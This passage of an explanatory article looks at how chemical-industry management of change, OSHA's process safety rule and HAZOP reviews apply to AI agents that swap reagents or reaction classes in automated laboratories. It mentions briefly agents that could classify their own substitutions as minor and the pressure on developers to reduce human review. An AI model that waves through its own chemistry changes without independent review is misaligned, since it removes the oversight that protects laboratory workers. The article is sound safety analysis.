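# Management of change for AI agents that alter chemical experiments

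## Why is an agent's change of reagent a safety question?

Management of change (MOC) is a written procedure for assessing, authorising and recording a change before anyone makes it. Chemical plants use it for changes such as a new raw material, a different pump, a higher process temperature or a reworded operating instruction. They need it because engineers study a process and find it safe as designed, but people then go on altering it for decades. Any alteration may invalidate part of the original study, usually without anyone intending it.

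Laboratories now face a similar problem. Since 2023, researchers have connected language models to laboratory equipment, and some of these systems choose which chemicals to mix. Such a system may replace a reagent overnight for good chemical reasons, when the only hazard assessment on file covers the old one. How much that matters depends on what the old reagent does and what the new one could do instead.

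### Reagents, heat and runaway reactions

A reaction turns starting materials into products. A reagent is a substance that a chemist adds to cause the reaction, which usually consumes it. An oxidant, for instance, is a reagent that takes electrons from another molecule. The solvent is the liquid in which the ingredients dissolve. A catalyst speeds up the reaction without being used up. A reaction class is a group of reactions that share a type of transformation, such as oxidation or amide formation (the joining of an acid to an amine).

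These names describe roles, and a substance's role can change. Dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO) is a common solvent, but it may react with a strong oxidant in the same vial. If it does, most of the liquid in the vial has become a reagent that nobody planned for.

Breaking chemical bonds takes energy and forming them releases it, so a reaction gives off heat when the new bonds are stronger than the old ones. Some reactions also give off gas, either because a small molecule such as nitrogen or carbon dioxide splits off in the main reaction or because an ingredient decomposes in a side reaction. The gas escapes from an open flask but builds pressure in a closed vessel.

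A reaction becomes dangerous when it produces heat faster than the vessel can lose it. As a rule of thumb, reactions double in speed with every 10 °C rise in temperature, so heat production grows exponentially. But heat loss through the vessel wall grows only in proportion to the temperature difference between the mixture and the coolant.

A mixture may sit steadily at 30 °C with a cooling jacket at 20 °C. If it warms by 5 degrees, heat production rises about 1.4 times and heat loss 1.5 times, so it cools back down. If it warms by 30 degrees, heat loss rises four times but heat production rises eight times. The mixture then gets hotter and reacts faster, which heats it further, until the reactants run out, the mixture boils over or the vessel bursts. Chemists call this a runaway reaction. Often the intended reaction starts the damage by heating the mixture to a temperature at which an ingredient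 or product decomposes, and the decomposition releases more heat and gas.

Size matters a good deal here. A vessel ten times as wide holds a thousand times as much mixture but has only a hundred times as much wall, so each litre gets a tenth of the cooling. A droplet of a few microlitres can therefore hardly run away, and a recipe that behaved well in a droplet may misbehave in a flask. (Tiny experiments do keep some hazards. Some chemicals are dangerous in very small amounts, and a robot that empties thousands of wells into one waste bottle mixes chemicals on a much larger scale than any single well.)

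A new reagent can simultaneously change how much heat the reaction releases and how quickly, whether gas comes off, and the temperature at which the mixture begins to decompose. A safety margin worked out for the first reagent may not apply to the second.

### One experiment, from proposal to vial

A self-driving laboratory is an automated laboratory in which software chooses the next experiment based on the results of earlier ones. In a typical one for organic chemistry, robots dispense liquids into plates of small wells and pass samples to instruments that identify what has formed. A chemistry agent is a language-model system that chooses the experiments and can send them to laboratory equipment or staff.

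This line of work goes back to systems such as Coscientist, which in 2023 connected GPT-4 to web search, code and laboratory hardware. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026) describe later systems in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, a review of work published up to early September 2026. One agent extracts a procedure from a published paper, translates it into a machine-readable chemical language, simulates it on the available hardware and then runs it. Its developers reported six syntheses on two robotic platforms. Another system divides reaction development among six specialised agents, with tasks ranging from literature search to interpreting results. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun also warn against giving the language model all the credit, since optimisers, instruments and ordinary control software do much of the work.

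OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes one experiment in enough detail to follow it from start to finish. OpenAI linked its model GPT-5.4 to Maria, a chemistry agent that the company Molecule.one runs with an automated laboratory. The system was given the open-ended goal of improving one of several important reaction classes. It generated and ranked thousands of proposals. Chemists read the few ranked highest and picked four to test.

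One of the four concerned Chan–Lam coupling, a class of reactions that join carbon to nitrogen. GPT-5.4 itself singled out primary sulfonamides, a family of compounds important in medicines, because the coupling works poorly on them, and suggested adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO. Maria turned this plan into grids of individual experiments, chemists made some corrections, and the laboratory ran the reactions and returned the analysed data to GPT-5.4. The system then proposed a second, more focused round. Over both rounds the laboratory ran 10,080 reactions, and the mean yield under the best conditions rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Chemists afterwards repeated the reactions by hand at bench scale for 14 pairs of starting materials, and 11 gave higher yields.

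The chemists' largest correction was to rule out DMSO as a solvent, because they worried it would react with some stronger oxidants that the grid included for comparison. OpenAI does not say whether they feared an accident or a spoiled comparison, though the second seems more likely in microlitre wells. Still, this kind of fault matters for safety. DMSO and the strong oxidants were each sensible choices, but combining them was a problem. The chemists caught it because they read the plan before it ran.

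The same project also shows that the word "substitution" gives little information about a change. In the second round, the system found that 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, a much cheaper relative of TEMPO, could replace it with little loss of yield. A laboratory log might record that swap as "TEMPO replaced by another oxidant", the same words it would use for a swap to one of the strong oxidants that had worried the chemists.

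Human reviewers do not always catch incompatible materials. InternetUA's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a later project in which Molecule.one combined Maria with Google's Gemini 4 Argon to find a way to delete one nitrogen atom from a molecule so that two fragments would join through a carbon–carbon bond. The system produced an idea within three days and later took 30 minutes to write a plan for 384 experiments, which chemists checked and adjusted. The results of the first experiments were disappointing. Two of the starting materials in most of the wells were incompatible, which neither the chemists nor the AI had identified beforehand.

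One experiment without the troublesome component worked. The team replaced that component, changed the conditions and obtained the product in 37 of 96 attempts. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports that the whole project took 31 days, from conception to validation.

The oversight wasted some wells and some time, and InternetUA reports no accident. But incompatible ingredients are among the first things reviewers look for in a hazard review, and here people who knew the chemistry well missed a pair of them. This doesn't prove that a safety check would have failed, because the chemists may have been checking mainly whether the plan would work.

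### Fixed bounds and open choice

Laboratory software could choose experiments before language models arrived. Kumar and colleagues recount that in 2020 a mobile robot ran 688 experiments on light-driven catalysts in eight days without a language model. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) describe the usual decision-maker in a self-driving laboratory as a black-box optimiser, a program that proposes settings, receives a score and proposes better settings. The standard method is Bayesian optimisation, in which the program fits a statistical model to the results so far, then picks the next experiment by weighing the predicted yield against the uncertainty of the prediction.

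Before such an optimiser can start, someone has to specify what it may vary and how far. It might be allowed to vary temperature from 20 to 60 °C, concentration from 0.1 to 0.5 moles per litre and time from one to twelve hours, all with the same chemicals. The optimiser cannot go outside these limits, so a hazard review can cover every condition it could try by finding and checking the most dangerous one. That is not always the hottest, because a cold mixture can accumulate unreacted material that later reacts all at once.

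Optimisers can also choose among chemicals, provided they work from a list. Ten oxidants and five solvents make 50 pairs, and a chemist could consider all of them in an afternoon. Kumar and colleagues describe a language model working inside a Bayesian optimiser that searched pools of 3,700 and 360,000 candidates in experiments on a catalyst. The larger pool is still a finite list, but it is too long for a chemist to consider every candidate.

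An agent based on a language model can also be useful when its choices are limited. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) reports an agent that took part in a screen of oxidants for making a dye, within limits that people had set for the campaign (a series of experiments towards one objective). The agent chose which samples to measure and interpreted the results, but its architecture required authorisation and validation for any operation that would change the state of the laboratory. In a simulation that replayed the recorded data, the agent reached the highest-yielding condition at about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

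Takahara and colleagues built an agent that grew thin films of lithium cobalt oxide. Over 18 experiments, it worked out how temperature governs crystal formation, partly by testing conditions it expected to fail. A failed experiment there meant a poor film, but the same approach would be more worrying in an agent that could choose its own reagents.

The harder case is an agent that can name any reagent or reaction class. Suppose a laboratory reviews an amide formation in DMSO between 20 and 60 °C. After three poor rounds, the agent proposes making the same product by an oxidative route, in the same solvent, at 40 °C. Every number is still within the reviewed range, but the chemistry has changed, and the solvent that was harmless in the first experiment may react in the second. A software check on temperature and concentration would let the new experiment through. Reviewers also could not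 have prepared for it by testing the worst case, because nobody had listed the possible experiments.

In *Molecular LLM Agents*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) say the size of this risk depends on how much an agent is allowed to do, whether its actions can be undone, which substances and equipment it can reach, and the consequences of a wrong decision. They argue that once an agent controls a laboratory, one bad command about the order of reagents, the temperature or the handling of a hazardous material could cause a spill, a fire or an explosion. They infer this from how the system's parts connect and give no count of accidents. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) argues that safeguards against anything from near-misses to catastrophic failures become more urgent as these laboratories take on a wider range of chemistry.

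### Reopening the hazard review

The process industries already have tools for changes of this kind. In a process hazard analysis (PHA), a team systematically studies what can go wrong in a process and what prevents it. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a PHA in which the team goes through the process part by part, using guide words such as "more", "no" and "other than" to imagine how each part could depart from the plan. Management of change (MOC) keeps such studies up to date by requiring someone to assess a proposed change before it goes ahead. A US workplace safety rule requires MOC at sites that hold large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals.

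Whether the same discipline can govern a chemistry agent depends on two questions. One is which of the agent's changes should reopen the hazard review. A laboratory has to reopen it for some changes, or it will eventually run the strong oxidant in DMSO, but it will get little done if it reopens the review for every 5-degree adjustment. The two TEMPO swaps suggest that the decision has to depend on what the new reagent does in that particular mixture, not simply on whether a reagent has changed.

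The other question is whether review can keep up with the laboratory. Molecule.one's *Research Partnerships* puts its laboratory's capacity at 12,000 reactions a week. At one minute per reaction, a reviewer would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, to check one full week's output. In practice, nobody would review each well separately, because wells on the same plate tend to share most of their chemistry. Even so, if an agent can plan 384 experiments in half an hour and a team needs several days to review the plan, the review limits how fast the whole laboratory can work.

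There is also some pressure to skip the review. Li and colleagues grade agents by how large a loop of work they can complete with no mandatory human decision inside it. On their scale, AutoLabs, an agent that writes instructions for laboratory robots, stays at the second of four levels because a person must verify each protocol before it runs. A compulsory hazard review before every experiment would limit an agent's grade in the same way, but constraints that people set at the outset would not. Developers who want a high grade therefore have a reason to prefer a single approval at the start of a campaign. That approval protects people only as far as it covers the chemistry the agent later chooses.

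## What does the US rule on management of change require?

The US rule on management of change (MOC) is paragraph (l) of 29 CFR 1910.119, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, issued the section in 1992 to prevent large releases of toxic, reactive, flammable or explosive chemicals. Its title is *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, and engineers call it the process safety management (PSM) standard. Paragraph (l) has five short clauses.

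In the preamble to its rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), OSHA called managing change one of the most important parts of a safety programme, because many of the accidents it had reviewed followed some change to a process. By then OSHA had little choice about including the provision, because Congress had passed a law in November 1990, a few months after OSHA proposed the rule, that required written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and facilities.

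### Which changes count

Clause (l)(1) requires an employer to write and use procedures for managing changes. It covers changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and any change to facilities that affects a covered process. A new reagent in a covered process is a change to process chemicals. The rule doesn't define "technology", but paragraph (d) lists the technical information an employer must hold under that heading, including the process chemistry, the largest intended inventory, and safe limits for conditions such as temperature, pressure and composition. If "technology" is read to cover the items on that list, moving to another reaction class changes the technology even if every temperature stays the same.

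The draft's list of changes in clause (l)(1) left out procedures. Air Products and Chemicals, an industrial gas company, argued that a rewritten operating instruction deserved the same scrutiny as a change to the piping. OSHA thought that other clauses of the draft already covered this, but added "procedures" to the list to remove any doubt. Oil and steel companies asked OSHA to cover changes to facilities only when those changes affect a process, and the final text does so. The building around a process in a steelworks can be very large, and many alterations to it don't affect the process inside.

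Within those limits, regulators read the clause broadly. Oregon OSHA's guidance for its inspectors, *National Emphasis Program (NEP)* (1993, last revised in 2018), applies MOC to "any change whatsoever" that may affect a covered process, except replacements in kind. In *Management of Organizational Change*, Fairfax (2009), then OSHA's director of enforcement, extended the point to staffing and budgets. Fairfax explained that if a plant cuts the number of operators, the remaining ones may be unable to follow the existing procedures. The procedures then have to change, and paragraph (l) applies. It also applies if a cut in the maintenance budget makes inspections less frequent. It does not apply to a head-office reorganization that doesn't affect the plant.

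By the same reasoning, a covered plant that let an AI agent choose raw materials in place of a process chemist would probably have to manage the handover as a change, even before the agent altered any chemicals, because the handover would alter the procedure for choosing raw materials.

### Replacement in kind

The only exemption in paragraph (l) is for a replacement in kind, which the rule defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". OSHA's draft put "replacement in kind" in quotation marks without explaining it, and Johnson Wax complained. Exxon proposed almost exactly the definition that OSHA adopted, because it wanted to rule out the reading that a new part must have the same brand and model number as the old one.

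The test therefore compares the new item with a written specification rather than directly with the item it replaces. If the specification for a gasket gives a material, a size and a pressure rating, any manufacturer's gasket that meets all three is exempt. Oregon OSHA, which also uses gaskets as its example, requires MOC when the new gasket differs in material, composition, shape, size or design. This looks slightly stricter than the federal definition, since a loosely written specification could allow two different materials.

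The exemption for replacements in kind covers more changes when the specification is loosely written. If the specification said only "oxidant", swapping TEMPO for a strong oxidant would count as a replacement in kind.

The exemption also affects what an inspector can later see. In a letter to a consultant, OSHA (2006) confirmed that an employer who judges a repair to be a replacement in kind need not carry out an MOC or keep a file to prove the judgement was right. The employer must still keep information on the equipment, including replacement parts. So there may be no record under paragraph (l) of the decision to exempt a change from review. That seems tolerable when a maintenance manager makes a few such decisions a week, but less so if software were making hundreds.

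### Five matters to settle before the change

Clause (l)(2) lists five matters that the employer's procedures must address before any other change. Suppose an employer wants to switch to a cheaper oxidant in one of the reactors at a covered plant.

It would start with the technical basis, which is why it wants the change and why it expects the new oxidant to work in this process. OSHA links this to the original design. Staff leave, and their replacements can't judge whether the cooling capacity or relief valve is still right for a different chemical unless they know why the first engineers chose it.

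The rule also requires considering the change's effect on safety and health. For an oxidant, that would include the heat and gas it produces, its toxicity, and what happens if it comes into contact with the other materials on site. Any modifications to the operating procedures must be considered too, such as adding the oxidant more slowly or storing the new drums separately.

Finally, the plant must set the time period for the change and decide what authorisation the change needs. The rule does not specify who signs, so an employer could let a shift supervisor approve some changes and send others to the site manager.

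Nobody commented on this list when OSHA proposed it, and the agency adopted it with one minor edit. The preamble therefore contains no guidance on how thoroughly an employer must address each item, although the list is the most important part of paragraph (l).

The item on time shows that the rule covers temporary changes, and nothing in paragraph (l) exempts them. The rule's Appendix C, which is guidance and does not bind employers, addresses them more directly. It warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes, and advises employers to set a time limit, monitor it, and make sure that equipment and procedures return to their original state afterwards. Otherwise a temporary change may become permanent. Appendix C also lists experimentation, new raw materials, a change of catalyst and attempts to improve yield as sources of change in process technology. A chemistry agent's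 work typically involves these activities, and a change that lasts for a single batch would still count.

### Training and records

Clause (l)(3) requires the employer to inform and train the people whom the change affects before the process, or the affected part of it, starts up. Some companies wanted this duty to cover only operators. OSHA refused, because maintenance workers and contractors who haven't heard about a change may cause an accident by doing their jobs as they always have, for example by opening a line that they expect to contain the old oxidant. OSHA did make a concession to the companies on timing, so the final rule requires training before start-up, rather than before the employer makes the change, as the draft would have.

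The remaining two clauses require the employer to update documents when a change makes them out of date. Clause (l)(4) covers the process safety information required by paragraph (d), and clause (l)(5) covers the operating procedures in paragraph (f). The employer must also certify every year that the operating procedures are current and accurate, whether or not anything has changed.

A new reagent will usually change the process safety information. Paragraph (d) requires data on the reactivity and the thermal and chemical stability of the hazardous chemicals in the process, and on the hazards of foreseeable accidental mixing. It also requires the design basis of the pressure relief system and an evaluation of what happens when the process goes outside its limits. Anyone who filled in those entries properly for DMSO and a strong oxidant would have found the problem that the Molecule.one chemists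 caught by reading the plan.

OSHA expects employers to keep MOC records on chemicals or equipment for the life of the process, as part of the process safety information. Employers can discard a record that concerns only procedures once they have incorporated it into the next update of the hazard analysis, at most five years later. They must also audit their compliance every three years, so they need to keep enough records for a representative sample. OSHA does not require a log of changes, but it recommends a tracking system, preferably a computer database, for sites with many changes under way.

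### No prescribed method of analysis

Paragraph (l) requires an employer to address the effect of a change on safety and health, but it does not specify a method. Paragraph (e), on process hazard analysis, is much more specific. It lists six methods, including checklists and HAZOP, and permits an equivalent. The analysis team must have expertise in engineering and process operations, with one member who knows the particular process and one who knows the method. The employer must update and revalidate the analysis at least every five years.

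Paragraph (l) contains none of these requirements. On its wording alone, one competent person with a checklist could assess a change of reagent, and nothing expressly requires a new HAZOP.

The preamble suggests that OSHA meant management of change (MOC) to cover what must happen before a modified facility starts up. Paragraph (i) requires a pre-startup safety review before highly hazardous chemicals enter a new facility, or a modified one if the modification is significant enough to change the process safety information. The draft left some companies unsure whether a modified facility also needed a hazard analysis before it could start. OSHA replied that it did not intend to require one, and that MOC would deal with whatever had to happen first. The final text requires a hazard analysis before start-up only for new facilities, while modified ones must meet the MOC requirements in paragraph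 (l).

A change of reagent may not trigger the pre-startup review. The rule defines a facility as the buildings, containers or equipment that contain a process. If a plant puts a new chemical into an old reactor and alters nothing else, it is doubtful that the plant has modified a facility. Paragraph (l) would then be the only check before the new chemical goes in.

OSHA has since qualified its position a little. Its current enforcement directive took effect in January 2024, and Keith (2024) adopted it for Alaska's inspectors in *Compliance Directive for the Process Safety Management Of Highly Hazardous Chemicals standard*. An appendix to the directive notes that an employer may have to update the hazard analysis before the five years are up if a modification is significant enough to change the process safety information. But the note is not mandatory, and it does not require the update to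 come before the modification.

The rule's most practical advice is in Appendix C. If a change has a minor and well-understood effect, a checklist may be enough, provided an authorised person reviews it and tells the people affected. A more complex or significant design change may call for a formal hazard evaluation, with approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. This is sensible, but it leaves the employer to decide which changes are minor, and someone who misunderstands the chemistry will get that decision wrong too.

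Enforcement does not fill the gap. Fairfax told inspectors to consider a citation when an employer has changed or is changing a covered process without having established or used written procedures, or when a review has addressed an identified hazard but the employer has been slow to take the necessary safety measures. Both faults are fairly easy to document, but a review that took place on time and missed the hazard is much harder to cite under paragraph (l).

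### Who has to comply

The PSM standard applies only to a process that contains a listed chemical at or above its threshold quantity, or at least 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg) of flammable gas or of liquid with a flashpoint below 100 °F (37.8 °C). Exceptions include fuel that a site burns itself and some liquids in unpressurised storage tanks. Among the examples in the directive that Keith reproduces, the threshold is 100 pounds (45 kg) for phosphine, 500 pounds for chloropicrin and 2,500 pounds for methyl bromide.

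Under the directive, a site counts the amount of a chemical present at any one moment, not the total it uses over a year. For most listed chemicals in a mixture, only the chemical's own weight counts. A 2,000-pound mixture that is half chloropicrin therefore counts as 1,000 pounds, twice the threshold. Small containers count together if they are close enough for a fire in one to release the contents of another. A warehouse full of hairspray and shaving cream can exceed the threshold this way, although each can holds very little propellant.

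A laboratory would have to add up its solvent bottles in the same way, but it would rarely get near the limit. Molecule.one's laboratory can run 12,000 reactions in a week. If each took up a full millilitre, far more than it actually does, the total would be about 12 litres, or less than 0.3% of the threshold for flammable liquids. Stock bottles and waste would add to that, but hardly enough to reach the threshold. Neither a low probability of release nor good engineering controls change the calculation. The threshold determines whether an employer must comply with the whole standard or none of it.

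The standard can apply to experimental work in some cases. It covers the manufacture of explosives in any amount. A pilot plant may hold enough material to be covered. A laboratory on a chemical site could become part of a covered process if its vessels are connected to that process or are close enough to be involved in a release. Otherwise, paragraph (l) would not apply to a typical research laboratory, even if an agent replaced every reagent.

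### EPA's parallel rule, and both rules in late 2026

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a similar rule to protect the public and the environment outside the facility. *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, an alert from the US law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reports that EPA based the strictest tier of its Risk Management Program on OSHA's standard in 1996. The program's MOC provision is 40 CFR 68.75. In the extract in J. J. Keller's *Management of change*, the duties to train workers and update records have the same wording as OSHA's, apart from the cross-references.

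EPA has its own list of chemicals and thresholds, and it addresses laboratories more explicitly. Under 40 CFR 68.115, a site does not have to count a substance toward the thresholds if a laboratory uses it under the supervision of a technically qualified individual. The exemption does not cover pilot plants or specialty chemical production. It is debatable whether a chemist has supervised an agent's overnight experiments if they only read the results in the morning.

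EPA proposed revisions to its programme in the Federal Register (2026) on 24 February, with comments due by 10 April. The proposal would realign EPA's requirements with OSHA's and remove what the agency regards as duplication. The amendments include changes to process safety information, hot work permits and the definition of a retail facility. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026), the proposal would significantly alter several requirements due to take effect in May 2027. EPA had expected to publish a final rule in late 2026, so anyone relying on the details should check whether it has appeared. Because the proposal aims to bring EPA's rules closer to OSHA's, the two MOC provisions seem unlikely to diverge.

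Paragraph (l) of OSHA's own rule still reads almost word for word as it did in 1992. Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026) dates the government's current list of planned regulations to 3 July, and J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* shows process safety management under "Long-term actions", the heading for rules that agencies don't expect to act on within a year.

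### What laboratories must do instead

Most US laboratories come under a different OSHA rule, the Laboratory Standard, 29 CFR 1910.1450. It applies where people use a variety of hazardous chemicals or procedures on a small scale, in containers that one person can handle easily and safely, and not as part of production. The employer must write and carry out a Chemical Hygiene Plan, appoint a chemical hygiene officer, train staff, and review the plan at least once a year.

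The closest provision to MOC is one on prior approval. The plan must state the circumstances in which an operation, procedure or activity needs approval from the employer, or someone the employer designates, before it begins. The employer chooses those circumstances, so one laboratory might list any work with hydrogen cyanide and any reaction that runs unattended overnight, while another lists much less. The provision has no equivalent of the five matters in clause (l)(2), and it does not require the approver to analyse hazards by any method or record the reasons for a decision.

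The Laboratory Standard is also mainly about exposure, meaning what workers breathe in or get on their skin. It requires the plan to include extra protection for work with certain carcinogens, reproductive toxins and highly poisonous substances. DMSO and many strong oxidants fall outside all three groups, so a plan that followed these categories closely could miss the combination. The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act still applies. It requires every employer to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury, but it sets out no procedure for reviewing a change.

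A laboratory can use the prior-approval provision to voluntarily adopt something like paragraph (l). If its plan requires approval whenever an agent moves to a new reaction class, the laboratory must legally enforce that requirement, because the employer has to carry out the plan as well as write it.

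## How does a HAZOP work, and how much is redone after a change?

Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries, a British company, developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). According to Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, it is now the world's most commonly used method of process hazard analysis. A HAZOP assumes that a process works well while it runs as designed, so the team looks for ways it could depart from the design.

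### Nodes, guide words and deviations

The team first needs an accurate description of the process. OSHA requires employers to compile the written process safety information before the analysis begins. The study leader then divides the process into nodes, such as a length of pipe, a vessel or one step of a procedure. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Chemical Process Hazards Analysis* (2004), a handbook for the department's own sites, warns that a team may miss deviations if a node covers too much of the process. If the nodes are too small, the study becomes tedious, and a cause may end up in a different node from its consequence.

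At each node, a process designer explains the design intent, which is what that part should do and under what conditions. A feed pipe, for example, might be meant to deliver 10 litres of solvent a minute at 15 °C. The team then combines guide words with parameters such as flow, temperature and composition to generate deviations. "No" with "flow" gives a blocked or empty pipe, and "more" with "temperature" gives overheating. "As well as" with "composition" suggests an impurity, and "other than" suggests the wrong material. The other standard guide words are "less", "part of" and "reverse". The team skips combinations that make no sense.

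For each remaining deviation, the team discusses what could cause it and what would happen next. The Department of Energy tells teams to work out the consequence as if active protection, such as a relief valve, had failed. Otherwise a team might call a deviation harmless when only one valve prevents an explosion. The team then lists the existing safeguards. If these look inadequate, it records an action and the person responsible for it. All this goes into one row of a worksheet.

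The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) advise teams to look for problems in the meeting and leave difficult solutions for later. After the last node, the team reviews the whole diagram again with extra guide words. OSHA requires the employer to schedule the resulting actions and document how it resolved them.

### What a batch process adds

In a continuous process, materials flow through the plant under fairly steady conditions. Most laboratory chemistry is instead a batch process, in which people or machines carry out a series of steps, often in the same vessel. An open feed valve may be correct in the fourth step and dangerous in the fifth, so the team has to study the procedure as well as the equipment.

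Each step becomes a node, and the deviations now include skipping a step, letting it run too long, or doing two steps in the wrong order. Mocellin and colleagues list four guide words: "early" and "late", which refer to clock time, and "before" and "after", which refer to position in the sequence.

Batch studies can get long. *How to Run an Efficient Procedural HAZOP Without Missing Real Risks*, a guide from the consultancy Safety Solutions, gives eight to ten guide words as a typical set for each step, so a 30-step procedure would produce 240 to 300 rows. The consultancy recommends leaving out combinations of step and guide word that add nothing, because a bored team does poor work. But a combination that adds nothing for one reagent may matter for its replacement.

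Bridges and Massello (2024), in *Optimizing PHA-HAZOP while maximizing brainstorming*, draw on more than 8,000 hazard studies by their consultancy and its associates. They tell HAZOP teams to record even deviations with no significant consequence, which lets a later reviewer see what the first team considered and dismissed. They also say that 80% of catastrophic accidents happen during start-up, shutdown and other non-routine operations. Even a continuous plant carries out these operations step by step, so the order and timing of the steps matter there too.

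### One step with two reagents

Suppose a cooled vessel holds a starting material dissolved in a solvent. An operator adds a liquid reagent over 60 minutes with the stirrer running. The reagent takes half an hour on average to react once it is in the vessel. The cooling system can remove heat at three times the normal peak rate. If the mixture gets too hot, an alarm sounds and the operator must close the feed valve.

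A chemist now proposes a different reagent. It gives the same product and the same total heat, but it reacts within seconds. The table shows eight rows from the study of this step, shortened, with the effect of the new reagent marked in the last column. The figures are for an invented example and assume that the temperature stays roughly constant. (In a real runaway, the slow reagent would speed up as the mixture warmed.)

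| Deviation and possible cause | Slow reagent | Fast reagent | Effect of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow: the reagent drum is empty | No product forms. No hazard. | The same. | None |
| More flow: the valve sticks open and the whole charge enters in 10 minutes | Heat output about doubles. The cooling copes. | Heat output rises sixfold and overwhelms the cooling. Action: fit a device that limits the flow. | Worse |
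| No mixing: the stirrer stops, then restarts | Reagent collects in a layer, then reacts gradually after the restart. The cooling copes. | The layer reacts almost at once after the restart. Action: make the feed stop automatically with the stirrer. | Worse |
| No cooling: the coolant pump fails near the end of the addition | The operator closes the feed, but about 40% of the charge has yet to react. Safeguard: a backup pump. | Closing the feed stops the heating almost at once. | Milder |
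| Less temperature: the coolant is too cold | Reagent builds up and reacts together when the mixture warms. Safeguard: a low-temperature alarm. | The reagent still reacts quickly, so little builds up. | Milder |
| Late cooling: the operator turns it on five minutes after the feed | The mixture has released very little heat. The operator has time to correct the mistake. | The mixture has released over ten times as much heat. Action: block the feed until the cooling is on. | Worse |
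| As well as: washing water remains in the vessel | Tests showed no effect. | Nobody has data. Action: test before approving the change. | Unknown |
| Other than: the operator connects the wrong drum | Safeguard: a label check. | A leftover drum of the slow reagent is now a wrong drum too. Action: remove old stock. | New |

Seven of the eight rows change, although the vessel, the volumes, the set temperature and the addition time all stay the same.

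The milder rows need as much care as the others. With the fast reagent, the backup pump looks unnecessary, so someone might reasonably propose removing it. If an operator then connected an old drum by mistake and the main pump failed, two-fifths of the charge could be left to react in an uncooled vessel. The team would find this hazard only by reading two rows together.

The team can't complete the row on washing water through discussion alone. The Department of Energy tells teams to recommend a follow-up study when a deviation has a realistic cause but unknown consequences. In a real study, the team would also need to measure or calculate the heat figures, since "faster-reacting" is too vague to show whether the cooling is adequate.

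### Choosing how much to redo

After a change, a company can choose between a checklist, a what-if study, a HAZOP of the affected nodes and a complete repeat of the HAZOP. A checklist is a standard set of questions based on past experience. In a what-if study, a team comes up with its own questions, such as "what if the stirrer stops?", without working through the guide words used in a HAZOP.

Many companies sort changes by how important they seem. One scheme on the website of AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, has three levels. Changes at the lowest level get a basic what-if checklist. Changes at the second level get a detailed one, and these include changes to processes with reactive or corrosive chemicals outside the areas that the US rule covers. The third level is for changes that could significantly affect design or operation, and the team chooses between a what-if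 analysis and a full process hazard analysis. This resembles the advice in the US rule's Appendix C.

Olsen (2021), in *Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment for Smaller Changes*, objects to this way of sorting. A hazard review is meant to find hazards nobody has noticed, so a company shouldn't decide how thoroughly to look by how hazardous the change seems. Olsen would sort changes by physical facts instead. If anything about the process changes, a team applies the company's usual method, whatever the size of the change. For a single component, this "mini-HAZOP" may take less than an hour or two. The team marks up the old worksheet, checks how the change affects each existing scenario, and looks for new ones.

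Olsen supports this with a case from a burner's fuel-gas system. The paperwork described the change as a controller upgrade, and the first screening found no change to the process. Another engineer then noticed that the project contained ten separate changes, seven of them to the process. A mini-HAZOP found that a valve which used to stay 6% open after shutdown would now close completely and trap a pocket of gas. This is only one case and the hazard was minor, but several other plants had already made the same modification without anyone noticing the hazard.

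Bridges and Massello are more flexible about the choice of method. They say a what-if study takes 30–40% of the time of a HAZOP and that some leaders get more thorough results from it. They recommend it where the risk and complexity are moderate, low or well understood. In the reagent example, a good what-if team could probably find all seven changed rows, whereas a team using a short checklist limited to temperature, volume and equipment would find none. For a new reagent, the choice of method therefore seems to matter less than whether the team has to go back through the old scenarios. Olsen's approach always requires this review, while a severity scale requires it only if someone first recognises that the swap is significant.

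HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, calls for a competent person other than the HAZOP chairman to decide whether a modification needs a HAZOP. In AIChE's *Introduction to Management of Change*, the reviewers are normally independent of the person who proposed the change, and a third party often gives final approval. An agent that classified its own substitutions as minor would meet neither standard.

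Repeating the whole HAZOP makes sense when the change alters the design intent of most nodes, as moving to another reaction class often does. The new route may need different ingredients, a different order of addition and a different way of isolating the product, so little of the old worksheet would still apply.

### Following the reagent downstream

A partial review can fail because the team reopens too few nodes. After a reaction, a chemist often adds something to destroy the leftover reagent, a step called quenching. The chemist then separates the product from everything else, called the work-up, and disposes of the rest as waste.

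A new reagent can affect all of these steps. The old quenching agent might not destroy it, or might react with it much more violently than it did with the old reagent. A by-product might give off gas during the work-up. Residues may also react in the waste container with material from other batches. The equipment and instructions for these steps are the same as before, so a reviewer who looked only at what people had changed would leave them out. It is safer to reopen every node that the new reagent, its by-products or its residues could reach, including the storeroom, where the new drums will stand next to other chemicals.

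Mocellin and colleagues note that HAZOP does not represent well how a deviation spreads, and that a team concentrating on one node may not realise that a small deviation there has large effects elsewhere. Bridges and Massello recommend linking the consequence of one deviation to the cause of another in the worksheet, so that a reader can follow an accident from node to node. They estimate that fewer than 10% of study leaders do this. Links would help a reviewer decide which nodes to reopen after a change, but the first team could only link the pathways it knew about. If a new reagent formed a by-product that the old one never did, the worksheet would have no links for it.

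### Revalidation every five years

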